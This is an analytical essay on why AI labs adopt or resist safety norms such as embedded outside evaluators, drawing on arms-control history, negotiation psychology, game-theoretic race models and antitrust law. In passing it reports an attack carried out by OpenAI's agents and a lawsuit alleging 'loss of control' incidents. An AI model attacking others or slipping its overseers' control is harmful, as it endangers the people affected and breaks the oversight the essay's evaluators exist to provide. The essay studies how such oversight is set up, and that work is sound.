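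In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Apollo says that a truly independent assessment requires evaluators to have the same access as an employee, but it called the pilot an ambitious first step.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period, though a company could reasonably begin with short, narrow projects to learn what goes wrong. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, but employees don't usually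 need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

### Whether the Accord gave OpenAI an easier standard

In its November announcement, OpenAI said its agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, where it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible, but OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He still welcomed the agreements because the four organisations were credible and OpenAI was working with them voluntarily.

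The Accord therefore gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet, and OpenAI used it. It's less clear that the Accord caused OpenAI to offer less, because OpenAI could have offered the same terms without it and called them a first phase, as it did anyway. Anthropic also signed the Accord, and the weaker text did not stop it from giving METR much broader access about two weeks later. The Accord's most likely effect was on the public argument. Before 29 September, OpenAI could only have measured its agreements against Altman's promise, and they would have fallen short. Afterwards, it could say it was keeping a commitment it had made to the president.

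The Accord leaves Google, Meta and xAI even more discretion, because none of them had promised employee-like access. None appears to have announced embedded evaluators by late November. Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models in the spring, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Their decision about taking part again will show whether they still accept that much access. xAI did not take part in the spring, and its main contribution to the norm so far is Musk's three-word post. Two months after Amodei's pledge, the norm was still far from a cascade, with one adopter on generous terms and another on narrow ones.

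### Why OpenAI promised so much so quickly

Amodei's essay can't have changed many minds at OpenAI in two and a half hours. *Private reasoning* there may have changed earlier, since Altman said pacing the frontier had been a primary topic of discussion in recent weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). OpenAI also had more direct evidence than a rival's essay, because its own agents had carried out the attack. If the attack convinced OpenAI's leaders, that counts as persuasion, though by an event rather than by Anthropic.

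The negotiations are evidence that neither company has deeply changed its mind. Both companies promised editorial freedom in public while seeking control over publication in private, so they fail Checkel's test of consistency. They may still be sincere, since a company can believe in independent evaluation and also worry that a visitor will take its methods to a competitor.

OpenAI's concern about its audience best explains how quickly it made its promise. In September reporters, lawmakers and much of the industry were discussing an attack by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic had just proposed a remedy and committed itself to it. If Altman had said nothing, he would have spent the following weeks explaining why OpenAI needed less supervision than Anthropic. With a one-line promise, he could answer the comparison immediately and leave the terms for lawyers to settle later. The later difference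 between the promise and the agreements also fits this explanation, because far more people notice a chief executive's pledge than a clause about approved employees.

Each company's own staff were part of that audience and had more influence than most. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies fear their employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. Staff can therefore put pressure on their managers by persuading them, shaming them, or threatening to leave, which would do material harm in an industry short of experts.

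The evidence of staff pressure is stronger at Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher whose dire warnings drew the attention of lawmakers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Amodei published his essay after researchers had left his company and voiced such concerns, although he did not give this as a reason. At OpenAI, staff pressure did not protect three employees who worked with evaluators or spoke up about safety. But within a day of their public complaint, the company repeated its commitment to outside assessors and said that contracts were nearly ready. This quick response suggests that it cared what its remaining researchers thought.

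OpenAI seems to have wanted to avoid publicly falling behind a competitor, and there is little sign that it was *imitating an actor it admired*. It copied Anthropic's promise down to the phrase about employees, but not the broad access or the limits on redaction that Anthropic later gave METR. A company that wanted to resemble Anthropic would probably have copied those too. If OpenAI was trying to keep up with a competitor, any narrowing of METR's access at Anthropic should reduce the pressure on OpenAI to improve its own terms.

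*Expected law* probably mattered to both companies, though neither simply wanted to prevent it. In July two members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have the government license independent organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI's head of global affairs told one of the sponsors that he supported that provision. In September California's governor signed two bills on such organisations. Anthropic had backed them in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day he signed.

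But companies can support regulation to shape it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, in an earlier proposal for federal rules, had suggested requiring frontier developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to Wiblin, however, Anthropic also quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring independent evaluations. Anthropic could therefore have been preparing for a national rule it had helped write, while avoiding a different rule in each state. A company that already has outside evaluators working inside it would also find such a rule easier to meet than its rivals would.

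Investors may also have been watching, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI faced a more immediate legal problem, because California sued it the same week it announced its agreements, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit may have affected the timing or wording of the announcement, but it can't be why OpenAI sought the agreements, because the company had been negotiating with evaluators since at least early October.

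## What changes when the norm-setter is a competitor

Competitors sometimes copy a rival's safety pledge quickly and sometimes not at all. Within hours of Anthropic promising to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI promised to do the same, although the two companies compete for customers, staff and investors. Russia and China have refused for more than four years to copy the American pledge on anti-satellite missiles. The table compares the cases, using "capable actors" to mean those able to do what the norm restrains.

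| Case | Norm-setter | Rival of those it asked? | Cost to adopters | Visibility of a breach | Capable actors that joined | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Other nuclear powers and many states without nuclear weapons | Partly | High for China | High for large explosions | All five recognised nuclear powers, but not India | No open test by a signatory in thirty years; in doubt since 2025 |
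| Landmine ban | Campaigners, the Red Cross, middle powers | No | Low for most, higher near Russia | Moderate | 36 former producers, but not the United States, Russia, China or India | Five members left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Anti-satellite missile pledge | United States | Yes, for Russia and China | Low for most | High | One of the four states that had tested | No destructive test reported since 2021 |
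| Military AI declarations | Netherlands and South Korea; United States | Partly | Low, then rising | Low | China joined once, the United States three times | Fewer endorsers in 2026 than in 2024 |
| Human control of military AI | United States and China | Yes | Almost none so far | Very low | Both | Nuclear version outlasted a change of president |
| Nuclear operators' inspections | The operators together | Barely | Moderate | High to inspectors | All American operators | Over forty years |
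| Responsible Care | Chemical makers' association | Yes | Low at first | Low for emissions | About 180 companies | Still running, with outside audits since 2005 |
| AI safety policies | Anthropic, with METR's proposal | Yes | Low now, high for later safeguards | Partial | Most leading American developers, few Chinese ones | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after 29 months |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Yes | Moderate | Low from outside | OpenAI, on narrower terms | Too early to judge |

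Norms changed practice most where the norm-setter had little competitive stake. Governments destroyed their landmines, and utilities let their peers inspect their reactors. Where a strong rival set the norm, capable states and companies mostly stayed out or accepted only the parts that required little of them. China's decision to stop nuclear testing is the main exception, though the critics who seem to have influenced China most had no nuclear weapons.

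These cases can't isolate the effect of rivalry, because the norms also differ in how burdensome and how visible they are. The landmine ban might have spread just as far if a great power had proposed it, since most armies hardly needed mines. Experiments are better for isolating rivalry, because a researcher can attribute the same proposal to different authors.

### The same proposal from different authors

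In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to make drastic nuclear cuts, varying only whom they named as its author. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent of people thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

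Psychologists use the term "reactive devaluation" for thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses this tendency.

The plan resembled a real one that Gorbachev announced in January 1986, which began with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons over five to eight years. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Gorbachev thought Reagan would find the plan acceptable because Reagan had said he believed in a world without nuclear weapons. The archive also cites an account in which Gorbachev used the plan to trap his own military into supporting deep cuts. The Americans who rejected the plan because they distrusted Gorbachev may therefore have been rejecting a more sincere offer than they supposed.

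Later experiments found the same tendency among people in an active conflict. In one of three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. In another, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Ross described a stronger result in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, where Israelis preferred a Palestinian plan labeled Israeli to an Israeli plan labeled Palestinian.

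A rival's reaction can also affect how people see a proposal the rival didn't write. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read about a concession their own side had offered. Their opinion of it depended on whether they read that the other side had accepted or rejected it.

Some of this discounting makes sense. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful evidence. Suppose the managers of Tarnfield, the invented AI company, think a new safety rule is as likely to help the company as to hurt it. They also think a rival would propose nine in ten of the rules that hurt Tarnfield but only three in ten of those that help it. If the rival proposes the rule, that alone lowers the chance that it helps Tarnfield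 from 50 to 25 per cent (3 in 12).

People may judge a proposal by who wrote it even after reading the terms, which ought to make the author's name matter less. Ross's Israeli respondents had the terms of their own government's peace plan in front of them and still liked them less when they were attributed to the other side. But the terms of a peace plan are open to interpretation, and Maoz and colleagues used their third study to explore whether people read the same words differently when they came from an adversary. If they do, a competitor who sets a norm should write it more precisely than anyone else would, with exact tests and dates, because distrustful readers will assume bad intentions wherever the wording is vague.

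The experiments probably overstate the problem for AI companies, because the respondents were members of the public judging proposals from enemies, while researchers at competing AI companies often know each other and have sometimes worked together. Political outlook mattered as well as nationality. Maoz and colleagues found that Jewish "hawks" and Arabs both thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people, but Jewish "doves" did not. People can therefore distrust an author from their own country, and a conflict of interest doesn't make everyone equally suspicious.

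### When the suspicion is justified

Competitors sometimes use rules against each other. In the standard account, *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided the measure hurts its competitors more. Suppose an evaluation programme costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. If the small company gives up, the large one may gain far more than $20 million in new business.

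States can do the same by choosing which weapons to count. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) studies the talks that led to START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability". The term originally meant a balance in which neither side had a reason to strike first, a sense associated with the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin.

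American negotiators kept the term "stability" but changed what it required. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that before the 1980s the United States had tried to limit Soviet advantages, such as larger numbers, while leaving American high technology unrestricted, including counterforce systems, which can destroy the other side's weapons and so make a first strike more tempting. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations continued this competitive approach in the language of stability. In Cameron's view, START I was a victory for the American idea of stability over the Soviet one and helped tip the nuclear balance towards the United States.

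A Soviet official would thus have had reason to distrust American talk of stability. Agreement on a phrase such as "human control" gives an advantage to whoever later decides what the phrase covers, and a rival with the best engineers can easily define safety as whatever its engineers do well. The history suggests that a suspicious party should ask whether the norm restricts anything the norm-setter is good at and still wants.

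A norm that serves the competitor who proposed it can still be sensible. The American pledge on anti-satellite missiles suited the United States, but debris from tests would threaten Chinese satellites too. A government that rejects every norm its rival benefits from will also reject those that would benefit both.

### How a rival can make itself believed

The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed an answer to this distrust in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A state that wants mutual restraint can prove it by making a concession that a state planning to cheat would lose too much by making.

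Being trusted might be worth 10 to a company that sincerely wants mutual restraint, because the arrangement will last, but only 6 to a company that intends to cheat, because others will eventually find out. Giving up 8 to gain that trust is convincing, because only the sincere company would still come out ahead. Both companies would give up 3, so a concession that small is unconvincing, and even the sincere company would refuse to give up 12.

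Kydd used this idea to explain how Gorbachev changed Western opinion after announcements such as the 1986 plan had failed to do so. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States. It also withdrew from Afghanistan, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. A government preparing to attack Western Europe would have been foolish to do these things.

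By this standard, the American pledge on anti-satellite missiles was a weak signal, since the Pentagon had little use for another destructive test. Anthropic's decision to give METR broad access to its internal systems was a stronger one, because a company with something to hide would be reluctant to let outsiders examine them. The promise to pause had been the strongest signal in Anthropic's safety policy. After Anthropic withdrew it, competitors who had taken it as proof of sincerity had less reason to believe the company's next promise.

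Another difficulty is that safety can be good for business. Williams and colleagues note that a company with a reputation for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and talented staff. It may also influence future regulation by acting early, and its reputation may suffer less if something goes wrong. These benefits give companies a reason to adopt safety norms, but they also make adoption less convincing to rivals, because a measure that pays for itself would appeal just as much to a company that cared only about profit.

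A competitor may find it easier to let someone else make the case for a norm. In the experiment with passers-by, support for the proposal was 36 points higher when it was attributed to analysts than when it was attributed to Gorbachev, and 46 points higher when it was attributed to Reagan. METR, which proposed safety policies before Anthropic published one, could make the case for them because it didn't sell a competing model. The Red Cross had earlier made the case for the landmine ban.

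Members of the audience's own group can be persuasive for a similar reason. In a series of experiments, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that people accept criticism of their group more readily from insiders than from outsiders. The retired American generals who supported a landmine ban had this advantage, as did the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing.

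If a neutral messenger depends on one competitor for money, access or future jobs, other competitors will start treating its advice as that company's advice. David Sacks's complaint about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff shows how quickly this can happen, whether or not the complaint is fair. An evaluator that works with several rivals on similar terms is less exposed to this suspicion.

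### Audiences that compare competitors

Praise from a rival is less valuable than praise from a friend, and it can be embarrassing. Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement worried that supporting the anti-satellite pledge would make them look pro-American. Similarly, if a company slows down and its main competitor congratulates it, the chief executive may have to explain the decision to shareholders.

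A competitor can create social pressure even if nobody cares what it thinks, because it gives other people a comparison. If only one of two AI companies offers a safety measure, customers choosing between them, researchers deciding where to work and reporters covering both will ask why the other doesn't. An announcement by a hospital or an airline would not put the same pressure on an AI company, because nobody expects the company to match their practices. This is probably why OpenAI answered Anthropic within hours, while years of proposals from academics and charities had produced much less.

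Comparison with a competitor can push a company to adopt a norm only if the audience can tell the two apart. Most people couldn't tell chemical companies apart in the 1980s, so a careful one got little credit. The public knows the leading AI companies individually, and each company's employees follow its rivals closely, so comparison should work better among them, at least for promises that outsiders can understand.

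Customer pressure works less well when the comparison between companies is technical, since few customers will study the terms of an evaluator's contract. Rivals know enough to spot weak terms and have a commercial reason to point them out. But they also have a reason to exaggerate, and the company under attack can dismiss accurate criticism as marketing. Outside experts can make these comparisons more credibly if the companies publish enough information.

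### Learning from a rival in order to overtake it

Although identification usually involves admiration, Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan (2022) argue in *Pathways to socialisation* that states often learn from powers they distrust and hope to surpass. They call this competitive socialisation. A weaker state adopts a dominant group's norms, and may come to hold them deeply, because doing so brings it status and lets it meet stronger states on more equal terms.

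Kobayashi and colleagues object to the usual comparison of states with teachers and students. Many studies of socialisation drew on Eastern Europe after 1989, where former communist governments wanted to rejoin Europe and saw Western governments as good examples. Kobayashi and colleagues think these conditions were unusual. For much of history, people outside the West have looked at Western powers with both fear and admiration.

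After 1868, the leaders of Imperial Japan studied Western law, government and military organisation, often at Western universities, to protect Japan from the countries they were copying. In 1885 Yukichi Fukuzawa, a leading advocate of Westernisation, compared Western civilisation to a plague and recommended exposing Japan to so much of it that the population would get used to it. Reformers in nineteenth-century China spoke of learning the foreigners' strengths to defeat them. Russian elites, who had adopted French so thoroughly that many used it among themselves, became better at defending Russian interests in European diplomacy.

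The two modern cases are Chinese peacekeeping and Russian development aid. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that both governments first rejected the dominant norms, then accepted them passively, and finally learned them actively. Rivalry with the West encouraged this change because it made competence in these fields a source of status, and neither government had to feel part of a community with its rivals.

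An AI company could copy Anthropic's safety policies because it wants governments to treat it as Anthropic's equal. Its executives could do this while resenting Anthropic, or even because they resent it.

However, the norms in these examples made the learner more capable. A modern army and fluent diplomats help a country compete, and sending peacekeepers gives it experience and influence. A country that gives up a missile test or a company that delays a model gains status only if others grant it for restraint, and may fall behind in the meantime. Rivals should therefore be quick to copy safety practices that also improve their products, such as better monitoring of AI agents, but under the theory of competitive socialisation they don't have the same reason to copy a pause.

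### When competition speeds adoption

Some norms spread because actors compete. *Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) studies the spread of bilateral investment treaties between 1960 and 2000. In these treaties, each government promises to protect the other country's investors and usually lets them take disputes to international arbitration. This limits what the government can later do about a foreign-owned mine or power station, but it may attract the money to build one.

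"Competing for Capital", a study of bilateral investment treaties, measured how directly developing countries competed for investment, for example by whether they sold similar goods or exported to the same markets. A country was more likely to sign treaties after its close competitors had signed. The study found some evidence that coercion and learning also played a part, and less that countries were imitating others with a similar culture. Most of the pressure was therefore material, since a government that refused to sign might lose a factory to its neighbour.

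Governments could join this rush even if it left them worse off. Guzman argued in an earlier article that developing countries might do better as a group if they all refused such treaties, even though each had a reason to sign. How quickly a norm is adopted is therefore a poor measure of whether it is good for those who adopt it.

Competition spreads investment treaties because a country that signs one takes capital away from those that haven't. Restraint usually has the opposite effect, since a company that delays its model may lose customers to rivals that release theirs. Competition will spread a safety norm only if joining wins something that rivals also want. Foreign buyers created such an incentive when they demanded Responsible Care membership, and a government would create one by buying AI only from companies with embedded evaluators.

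In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model mathematically when a race rewards carelessness. Two developers compete for a large prize. A careful developer pays for safety at every step, while a careless one works *s* times as fast but has probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. If both make the same choice, they share the prize.

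Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if the speed gained by carelessness doesn't make up for the risk. When the prize is large enough for the cost of safety to be negligible, this requires *p* to exceed 1 − 1/*s*. But each developer may also face a rival of the other type. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one, at *s* times the speed. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. If developers tend to copy whoever is more successful, carelessness spreads unless *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

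Suppose carelessness makes a developer 50 per cent faster, so *s* is 1.5. The formulas then give thresholds of 33 and 78 per cent. If the risk of disaster is between these thresholds, both developers would be better off being careful, but competition pushes them towards carelessness. Above 78 per cent, careful developers win without any help. As more developers join the race, this upper range shrinks and eventually disappears.

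Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. The promises are voluntary, but the penalty for breaking one is being slowed down. In the zone of conflict, this produces more safety than punishing carelessness alone, and it leaves developers free to take risks when the danger is low. The promises have to be backed by penalties, either from the other developer or from an outside institution. Of the industry cases, only the nuclear operators had anything close to this, through their insurer and regulator.

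The model probably makes carelessness look better than it is, because in the model a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's winnings and harms nobody else. If an AI system could cause widespread damage, the public would want caution at levels of risk where both developers would choose to race.

### How many have to join first

A norm-setter also needs to know whether one example will be enough. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, is the best-known treatment of this problem. In the paper's model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

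In Granovetter's example, a hundred people stand in a square. One will riot without any encouragement, another will riot once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person breaks a window, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with a threshold of one is replaced by someone with a threshold of two, only one person ever riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so we can infer little about a crowd's average member from how the crowd behaves. This is one reason Finnemore and Sikkink could find tipping points only after they had occurred.

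A slightly fuller example shows how competition changes the result. Ten actors consider adopting a norm, and the cost *c* of adopting it is 0 for the first, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9. Each actor's gain from joining is

U = s·k − c − d·(9 − k)

Here *k* is the number of others who have joined, *s* (no longer speed) is the approval an adopter gets from each of them, and *d* is what the adopter loses to each competitor that stays out. An actor that stays out gets zero. Actors join, or remain members, when U is at least zero. Members who would do better outside leave before anyone new can join.

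If the members least burdened by the norm always join first, a group holds together when its most burdened member doesn't want to leave. The table gives that member's gain in groups of different sizes.

| Number of members | s = 1, d = 0 | s = 1, d = 0.5 | s = 2, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

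When there is no competitive loss, the actors join one after another, as in Granovetter's first crowd. The actor with a cost of 0 joins without any other members, the actor with a cost of 1 joins once there is one other member, and so on.

A competitive loss of 0.5 for each rival outside prevents adoption from starting. Even an actor with no other cost would lose 4.5 by going first, with nine rivals outside. If a government assembled nine members, the one with the highest cost would still lose 0.5 and leave. Each departure would add to the losses of those who remained, until nobody was left. Once all ten have joined, they can just barely hold together, and a single departure would start the collapse.

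Doubling the value of approval gives no one a reason to go first either, since approval is worth nothing until others have joined. But the minimum number of actors needed to bring in the rest is now four. If the four with the lowest costs join on the same day, the one with a cost of 3 gets 2 × 3 − 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 and stays. The next actor then gains 1.5 by joining, and everybody else follows.

This is an argument for getting competitors to commit together, as the White House did with seven AI companies in July 2023. It also applies to leaving a norm. When four defence ministers proposed leaving the landmine ban together, none of their countries had to go first. A company that adopts a norm alone needs another reason, such as conviction or the trust premium. Suppose the actor with the lowest cost gains 5 from customers when it adopts the norm, so its cost is −5. With *s* at 2 and *d* at 0.5,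 it joins alone and gains 0.5, but nobody follows. Its joining only reduces the number of others who must join at once to three. Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators looks somewhat like this so far, although OpenAI's partial adoption doesn't fit neatly into a formula where actors either join or stay out.

The formula leaves out much that mattered in the cases. It counts every actor equally, so a refusal by the leading AI company does no more harm than a refusal by the smallest. It assumes that everyone can see who has really joined, which rules out symbolic adoption. It also assumes that costs never change, so argument and new evidence can't persuade anyone, and that the norm itself brings no safety. Hold-outs get a payoff of zero, though in practice a company that stays out may gain customers as its rivals slow down, or become the target of everyone's criticism. The numbers are useful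 for showing how the outcome can change abruptly, but they can't predict what any industry will do.

### Companies may not be free to agree

States can negotiate joint limits on their own conduct without anyone else's permission, as the American and Soviet governments did with their missiles. Companies that make a similar agreement may break competition law, which in the United States and the European Union forbids many agreements that restrict competition.

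An AI company can usually slow its own work legally. It can also read a competitor's published policy and independently adopt a similar one. Companies take on legal risk when they agree with competitors to delay products, limit production or share commercial plans. Joining a norm one by one is therefore the safest route under competition law, but in the example it failed as soon as competition became costly. The coordinated start that succeeded carries more legal risk.

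A norm that competitors adopt for a good purpose can still break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association whose code of ethics forbade members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The court held that the law doesn't allow defendants to argue that competition itself is unreasonable.

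Regulators may punish companies for agreeing on how safe or clean a product should be. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to exceed the legal minimum is easier to defend, but regulators may still investigate it. In 2019 the US Department of Justice investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. It closed the case a few months later without taking action.

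*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines how cooperation on safety between AI developers may conflict with rules meant to keep them competing. The risk depends on what the developers agree to do. If they publish a common method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, each company can still decide when to release its products, but a joint promise to release nothing for six months directly restricts competition, even if the companies have good reasons for it.

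Governments can reduce the legal risk by setting the limit themselves or by changing the law. Congress has reduced the legal risk for joint research and for organisations that set technical standards, mainly by limiting damages and requiring courts to consider the benefits of cooperation. A similar law could cover agreements to slow the training of AI models. It would need to specify which agreements qualified and who would supervise them, because companies could use a safety pause to protect their profits or keep out new competitors.
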